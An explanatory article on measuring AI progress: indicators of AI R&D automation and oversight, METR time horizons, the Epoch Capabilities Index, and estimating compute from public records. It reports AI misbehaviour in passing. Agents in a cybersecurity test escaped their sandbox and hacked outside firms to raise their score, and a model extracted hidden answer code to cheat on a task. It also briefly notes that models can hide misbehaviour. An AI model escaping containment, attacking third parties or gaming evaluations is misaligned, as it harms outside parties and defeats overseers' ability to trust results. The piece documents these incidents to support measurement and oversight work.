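# Tracking AI progress: what companies, independent researchers and governments can measure and publish

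## Why AI progress is tracked and who holds the data

Tracking AI progress means repeatedly measuring, using the same method, how fast artificial intelligence is improving and why. The quantities measured are called indicators. Most of the tracking concerns frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When one of them releases a model, anyone can run it on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) and compare its score with those of older models. But the companies also use their models to develop the next generation. It is harder for outsiders to measure how much of that research AI now does and how much it speeds up the work, because the evidence has to come from the companies' own accounts, server logs and staff.

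Much of the current discussion starts from a March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, in which Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) described fourteen indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D) and the consequences. They want companies and third parties to start tracking these indicators, with support from governments. They object that existing data consists mainly of benchmark scores, which may not reflect what happens inside a working laboratory.

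### The four stages of AI research

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages, similar to those in most experimental sciences. Researchers choose ideas about what to try, what to try first and what might explain an odd result. They design experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, which can be as simple as starting a program or as difficult as spreading a job over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results and use them to develop the next round of ideas.

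A team might suspect that a different mix of training text would make a model better at arithmetic. To test this, someone has to decide that the idea is worth the computing time, build the data sets and the code that compares them, train a model on each, step in if a run goes wrong, and judge whether the difference in scores is real.

AI helps at each of these points, though unevenly. By early 2026, coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, had moved furthest into the design stage. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on choosing ideas by Wen and others, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. AI also draws charts and finds patterns across experimental runs. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI can monitor a large training run.

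AI research automation is the use of AI to carry out any part of this sequence. It ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI agents taking an idea through all four stages on their own. Automating one stage also changes what people do in the others. For example, a researcher who no longer writes code may spend the day checking that an AI designed and ran the experiment correctly. The automated share of research is hard to measure because the list of tasks keeps changing in this way.

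### What an indicator can track

Some indicators track what models can do. A tester gives a model tasks that resemble research, such as reproducing a published paper, and scores the result. These tests are fairly easy to repeat, and companies already publish many of them. But real research has vague goals, long delays and messy feedback, so a rising score shows that the automation of research is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

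Other indicators track how much the researchers use AI. A company may own a model that could do a job and still give the job to people, because the model fits badly with the company's tools or because nobody trusts it yet. Benchmarks don't measure this use, but time records, budgets and staff surveys can.

Using AI to do AI research could also affect the speed of progress and human oversight, though neither effect is automatic. Automated researchers could work around the clock, in as many copies as the available compute (the computing work needed to train or run AI) allows, and their improvements could make the next generation of automated researchers better still. But experiments also need compute, and if compute is what limits progress, extra researchers, whether human or automated, may add little. Chan and colleagues consider at least some speed-up plausible and leave its size open. They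 also ask which work would speed up. Safety research may gain less than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that has stopped misbehaving.

They define oversight as both understanding the research process and having informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code. They ultimately want to track the oversight gap, which is the oversight the work needs minus the oversight it gets. Automation can widen or narrow this gap. The gap could narrow because AI agents leave extensive logs that reviewers can search, and because people with less routine coding to do could spend the time on review, though they could also spend it on building stronger models. The gap could widen because agents produce more code and make more decisions per day that someone has to check, and because researchers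 who give up hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

Indicators also differ in whether they move before the change of interest (leading) or after it (lagging). A model's score on AI research tasks is a leading indicator of automation, because a model has to be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. Capital share, the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute, is a lagging indicator. It rises once AI has taken over work that the company used to pay people to do, though it sometimes rises for other reasons, such as a change in the price of compute.

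Many of the fourteen indicators lag, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and there may be little room left to act by the time a figure looks alarming. Bottlenecks make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes people 100 days and that AI learns to do 90 of those days' work a hundred times faster. The project now takes about 11 days, nearly all spent on work that still needs a person, perhaps choosing the research direction. If AI then takes over that work at the same speed, the automated share rises from 90% to 100%. That looks like a modest step on a chart, but it shortens the project from 11 days to one.

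### Who can see what

Companies have by far the most data. They know how they divide their compute because they have to plan and reserve hardware months ahead. They also know what they spend, who works on which team, and what their unreleased models can do, and they can survey their staff at any time. But no company has the same data about its rivals, so none can measure the pace of the whole industry. Companies may also define a category such as "experiments" differently, which would make their combined figures misleading.

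Non-profit research organisations mostly work without access to companies' internal data. They can test released models, count researchers using sites such as LinkedIn, and roughly estimate, from reported spending, how a company uses its compute. They cannot get finer detail, and in 2024 many frontier companies also stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pretraining, the first stage of training a model.

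Companies sometimes give independent organisations access to internal data. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's data for about eleven weeks from mid-August 2026 and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

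Governments, unlike companies and non-profits, can oblige every company to report, keep the answers confidential, and combine them into an industry-wide total or average that hides each firm's figure. Until a government uses that power, it depends on what companies volunteer. Chan and Huamani write that in the United States, details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

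### The March 2026 recommendations

Chan and colleagues assign work to each of these groups. They chose indicators they consider relatively neglected, so the table below lists places to start and does not rank them by importance.

| Who | What to do | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Compare how fast AI is automating safety research and capabilities research | Tests of models on AI research tasks; staff surveys. Controlled trials of people, AI and mixed teams take much more effort |
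| Companies | Track how automation affects oversight | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; researchers' use of time; lists of what AI may do without approval. Records of AI subverting research take more effort, and studies of defects in AI output the most |
| Companies | Track how much research AI actually does | Number of researchers; compute allocation (how a company divides its compute between uses); capital share. Researchers' use of time takes somewhat more effort |
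| Governments | Build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry aggregates | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; incidents of AI subverting research; compute allocation; capital share |
| Third parties, such as non-profits | Estimate indicators from public sources | Compute allocation; number of researchers |
| Third parties, such as non-profits | Create tools and design surveys | Time-tracking software; surveys on productivity and on AI's part in high-stakes decisions |

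Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each indicator is, which helps explain the governments' row. They rate compute allocation as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and productivity to competitors, and AI's part in major decisions as highly sensitive because it exposes internal strategy. Few companies would publish such figures unprompted, which is the reason for proposing confidential reporting. Benchmark results and staff surveys get a low rating, and companies already publish some of both.

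Compute allocation is also the only quantity all three groups would produce figures for. Companies would draw on their records, governments would use confidential reports, and non-profits would make estimates. Companies would collect most of the fourteen indicators themselves, which makes the figures hard to verify, but an independent estimate of compute allocation offers at least a rough check on that figure.

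Chan and colleagues do not rely on any single indicator. They would be seriously concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-generated work, but either change alone could have an innocent explanation.

### Why the figures became urgent in 2026

In March, the case for tracking still relied on forecasts, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that the company would have an automated AI researcher by 2028. By the summer, people inside the companies were describing such automation as close or already under way. In June, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, Anthropic reported that its models were increasingly able to design and develop their own successors, and argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

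On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken out of their sealed environment and reached the internet. They had then hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other firms to raise their score. OpenAI paused its model training. Altman later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration.

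A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the following day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but they do not call for an immediate one. They argue that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone, and concede that nobody can predict exactly how much automated research will accelerate progress. Measurement bears on both points. For example, a company that agrees to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to tell whether they have.

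Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors, and that the July incident had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do with greater capabilities. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and committed Anthropic to the first step at once.

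Five days later, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The stated aim, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), is to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

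By November such figures had begun to have consequences. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds ever better AI. Such limits would require an agreed way to measure speed. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold based on the speed of progress. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, provided that automation plausibly explains the increase.

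Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version.

### Hype and hasty rules

A chart of AI building AI can both alarm a regulator and excite an investor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but the same suspicion easily extends to the numbers the industry publishes about itself. The suspicion was already familiar. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous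 AI* (2026) had predicted that an earlier set of Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic was using fear as marketing and wanted rules designed to lock in its lead.

Chan and colleagues describe how selective reporting could arise. Companies with strong results will probably share them for marketing and recruitment, while weak results may never be published. They add that a company that fears government intervention could understate how much it has automated. A sceptical reader therefore can't just assume that every figure is too high.

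The worry about hasty rules is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable, and a single dramatic number might well have the same effect. The evidence is seldom clear enough to justify a rule on its own. Even with internal access, METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Researchers also dispute whether automation matters as much as the companies believe. Erdil and Barnett, whom Chan and colleagues cite, argue that automating AI research would probably not accelerate progress by itself. If they are right, a rule that tied restrictions to the automated share of research would target something that doesn't speed up progress on its own.

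Both objections apply most strongly to a single headline figure that a company chose itself. Keeping figures private would not prevent hype or bad law, because legislators would still hear the companies' claims and would have less evidence to check them against. Chan and colleagues would rather have outside organisations corroborate company results, or collect some of the data themselves under a standard protocol, starting with the surveys of researchers.

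## Scoring released models over time

Benchmark scores are hard to compare over long periods because benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the ceiling and the benchmark no longer separates them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from genetics to law, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results. Harder tests replace the old ones, but nobody can directly compare 45% on a new test with 90% on an old one.

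METR and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, have each built a score meant to stay useful longer than any single benchmark. METR expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, while Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. People plot either score against models' release dates and read the slope as the pace of progress.

### How METR measures a time horizon

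A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To measure it, METR needs tasks of very different lengths that a computer can mark. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person seconds. One that takes about eight hours is to write a faster version of a program that tests trading strategies.

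METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value instead.

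METR then runs the model on each task, usually six to eight times. It connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and see the results, and adjusts this set-up on a small separate group of tasks. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before the results go into the analysis.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

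$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. METR's software finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the passes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

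The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80% it is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon *h* of 12 hours and a slope *β* of 0.6 (an invented value, using natural logarithms). The curve predicts that it will pass about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Either 12 hours or 1.2 hours could be correctly quoted as the model's horizon, so readers need the success rate to interpret the figure.

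METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for people, and that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours, though readers often take it that way. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The workers who were timed had about as much context for each task as a new hire would. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

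### When the tasks run out

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) reported that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, testers need both tasks that the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails, but none of the 228 took longer than about 30 hours. A time horizon becomes very uncertain when the tasks are saturated, because little in the data limits how high it could be, whereas scores on a saturated MMLU bunch together below the ceiling. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might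 have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to eight hours or to 20.

With so few hard tasks, the statistical choices start to matter too. METR tried several reasonable alternatives:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

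The 9-hour result, in which extra passes lower the model's score, comes from the shape of the curve. A strong model occasionally fails a trivial task, and the formula can only fit such failures by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. When METR removed the failures on short tasks, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

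METR also analyzed its private tasks separately, in case test data had leaked. If a task and its solution are online, a model may have seen them in training and can repeat the answer without being able to do the work. About 15% of METR's tasks were public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but reduced that of Opus 4.6 by 40%. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the results were legitimate because the model was also strong on similar problems elsewhere. METR attributes the drop to the fact that a handful of tasks can now change the whole estimate. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement about its training data.

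Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculated that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

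Estimates of a task's length take less work than timed attempts but are less accurate. METR calculated that four in five estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks listed as longest will include many whose length METR has overestimated, and a model that passes them gets too much credit. One correction for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

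The test set-up also affects the result. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It believes that the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a time horizon describes a model in a particular set-up.

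### Doubling times and the November update

The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in late November to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. An error as large as the differences between individual workers could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR had overstated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

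An error changes the slope if it affects new models more than old ones. Until March 2026, METR's software applied a statistical penalty that made the fitted curves too flat. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, so the error had also exaggerated recent growth. ErnestScribbler raises another possible error. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best workers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and the doubling time is wrong. Nobody outside METR can check whether this happened.

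On 20 November METR published new results from a changed set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation, models now usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

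METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer at once. A computer can't check a choice of research direction this way, although Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

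The two best-known figures imply slower growth than METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours twenty months later. That 27-fold increase is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At METR's rate, there would have been about 5.6 doublings, giving 47 hours. Rounding accounts for some of the gap, since starting from the original 50 minutes gives five doublings, or one every four months. METR also estimates its trend from many models rather than just two figures.

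More seriously, the two figures come from different sets of tasks. If the new set included more tidy optimisation problems, which suit AI well, a model with a horizon of 15 hours on the old tasks might score 27 hours on the new ones without having improved. If the new tasks were messier, the comparison could hide real progress. The 4.2-month figure therefore combines AI progress with the effect of changing the test, in unknown proportions.

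Testers can separate the two by running the same models on both sets. That gets harder with time, because companies withdraw old models and new scaffolds don't always work with them. When METR changed its tasks in January, it rescored only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before, and warned that the old and new growth rates were not directly comparable.

Even on a fixed set of tasks, equal multiples of time may not be equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, used the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizon rose from four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with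 OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which covers most of the range where difficulty barely rose. Progress over that period therefore probably looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different approach to saturation. It uses item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. In the index, AI models take the place of the people and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions. In its basic form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

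$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The curve has the same shape as METR's. But METR starts with a difficulty that it has measured in human time, while Epoch has to work out difficulty from the scores.

The index can compare models that have no test in common because the benchmarks overlap. In an invented example, an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C. On B, the old model scored 50% and the new one 80%. If *a* is 0.1 for B, the formula puts the new model about 14 points higher. Its score on C then shows how hard C is, and any later model that takes C can join the scale. A saturated benchmark does little harm as long as newer ones cover the best models.

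However, the result is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Readers can picture six hours of skilled work more easily than 150 points on the index. Epoch has to fix the scale somewhere, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a 20-point difference represents a gap as large as the one between those two models.

Small gaps on the index are weak evidence that one model is better than another. In Epoch AI's figures for models released up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 and GPT-5.2 had 152, but their confidence intervals overlapped, at about 152 to 158 and 149 to 157. The index also inherits faults that its benchmarks share. If companies train their models specifically for the kinds of test that researchers like to publish, most of the scores rise together, and combining them won't show that this has happened.

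### Reading acceleration from a break date

To test whether progress has sped up, analysts often pick a date, fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divide the second slope by the first. A result of 2 means that scores have risen twice as fast since that date, called the break. When Epoch AI did this for the best score on its index, it found 90% faster growth after a break in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration after a break in October 2024. Both dates fall roughly when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The two measures are built very differently, so finding a break in 2024 in both is decent evidence that something changed, though the estimates of how much differ considerably.

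A break near the end of the data is much less trustworthy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published an analysis based on its own version of the index, which also used internal benchmarks. Its earlier models had followed a steady line, and Mythos Preview was well above it. Anthropic calculated the speedup with the break at two successive models:

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speedup |
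|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

Moving the break by one model hardly changes the earlier slope, which uses years of data, but it more than doubles the later slope, because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's score were three points too high, which is about the margin of error on Epoch's top scores, the later slope would be too steep by about 18 points a year. Correcting the score would reduce the speedup from 4.28-fold to just over 3-fold. An analyst who chooses the break date after seeing the scores can unintentionally add to this error, since the most striking break is likely to be just before an unusually good model.

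Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue. Its next model, Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, returned to the earlier trend. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not help from AI. A steeper trend isn't enough to establish whether AI help caused the gains, because better ideas, more compute and automated research would all make the trend steeper.

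More data was available by autumn, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue from public models alone that there had been a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. A single jump would leave models a fixed distance ahead of the old trend, whereas a faster pace would keep widening the gap. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold, and a single jump no longer fitted the data. METR, which saw internal data, also put the speedup at about twofold. Outsiders see only the models that companies release, on dates the companies choose, so they may be late to notice an acceleration.

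In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no good vertical axis. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on a capability index, or one doubling of a time horizon, is always the same amount of improvement. If four models released a year apart score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which looks like acceleration, although the models and their order are the same. The statistical methods behind the index do fix the spacing between scores, but partly by convention. The claim that "progress sped up by 90%" could therefore be right on that one scale and still be a poor guide to how much more useful the models have become.

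### Scores and useful work

Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, but a computer can't mark much of real work. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of software projects to review code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. All the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to METR's *Notes*. METR warns against taking benchmark scores at face value, but adds that human feedback or a better set-up might make the agents more useful than this result suggests.

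The gap may be much wider for work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on Epoch's index to predict their time horizons, and compared the predictions with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

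Those ratios are uncertain because Naam's expected horizons are converted from another scale and METR's tests showed that the 80% figure is sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. Some everyday requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would shorten a company's internal horizon. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33, and the direction of the difference agrees with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

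Epoch has tested its own index against useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), it gave six recent models tasks that its staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly level at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points lower than Fable.

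One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite ranking. But a near-tie on the index doesn't guarantee equally useful work. The models did best on well-defined jobs, such as analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached a contractor's level. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so grading by AI models, though much cheaper, could have hidden some of these failures.

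## Estimating compute, spending and staff from public records

To judge how much of an acceleration in AI progress comes from extra compute, outsiders need to know how much compute companies have, and few companies publish that. Analysts estimate it from things that are hard to hide, such as buildings, power supplies and chip purchases, and from the accounts companies file when they sell shares. They use similar records to make rough estimates of spending and staff.

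### Two routes to training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training one model. Anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of training data can estimate it with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes in training. For each token, training takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, plus about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. The total is therefore about 6*ND* operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those *N* should count only the parameters in use.

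The other route starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of that peak because they have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. Suppose a company runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The run uses 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

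Because this is a multiplication, an input that is 20% too high makes the answer 20% too high. The table changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 40,000 chips, not 50,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 30% utilisation, not 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50% utilisation, not 40% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 120 days, not 90 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

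Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an analyst who guesses the wrong format can misestimate compute by a factor of two from that mistake alone. When several inputs are uncertain, their errors partly cancel if they are independent. If three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the worst case is a factor of 3.4, but the combined uncertainty is closer to a factor of two.

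Estimates for real models can be much less precise. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either end of this range, but OpenAI has published nothing that rules out either.

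Epoch prefers to calculate operations from parameters and data when it can, because that avoids guessing the utilisation. It also grades its estimates by how accurate they should be. Nine times in ten, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch grades its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because it had only second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A factor of 31 in either direction is a nearly thousandfold range, which is too wide for comparing rival companies' current models.

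### From rooftop fans to chips

Data centres for AI produce so much heat that most need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts use these pictures to estimate the number of chips at a site. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so they can use this estimate to work out the power available for computing. They then divide that power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips.

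Local permits can be used to check estimates of data centre capacity. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often lists the number of generators and sometimes includes blueprints. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch's analysts estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit document. They have also made large mistakes, such as an initial estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which is impossible for a building of that size. They had mistaken its air-cooled equipment for evaporative towers. Epoch now expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

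Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was a harder case because Epoch had to infer almost everything. Cottier and Bye (2026) began with satellite images of the campus's three zones in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They left out the northern zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for many AI chips. The other zones had four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Three of these buildings appeared to be running. Some images showed coloured ghost images of the fans, a sign that they were turning, and vapour above a cooling tower at one building.

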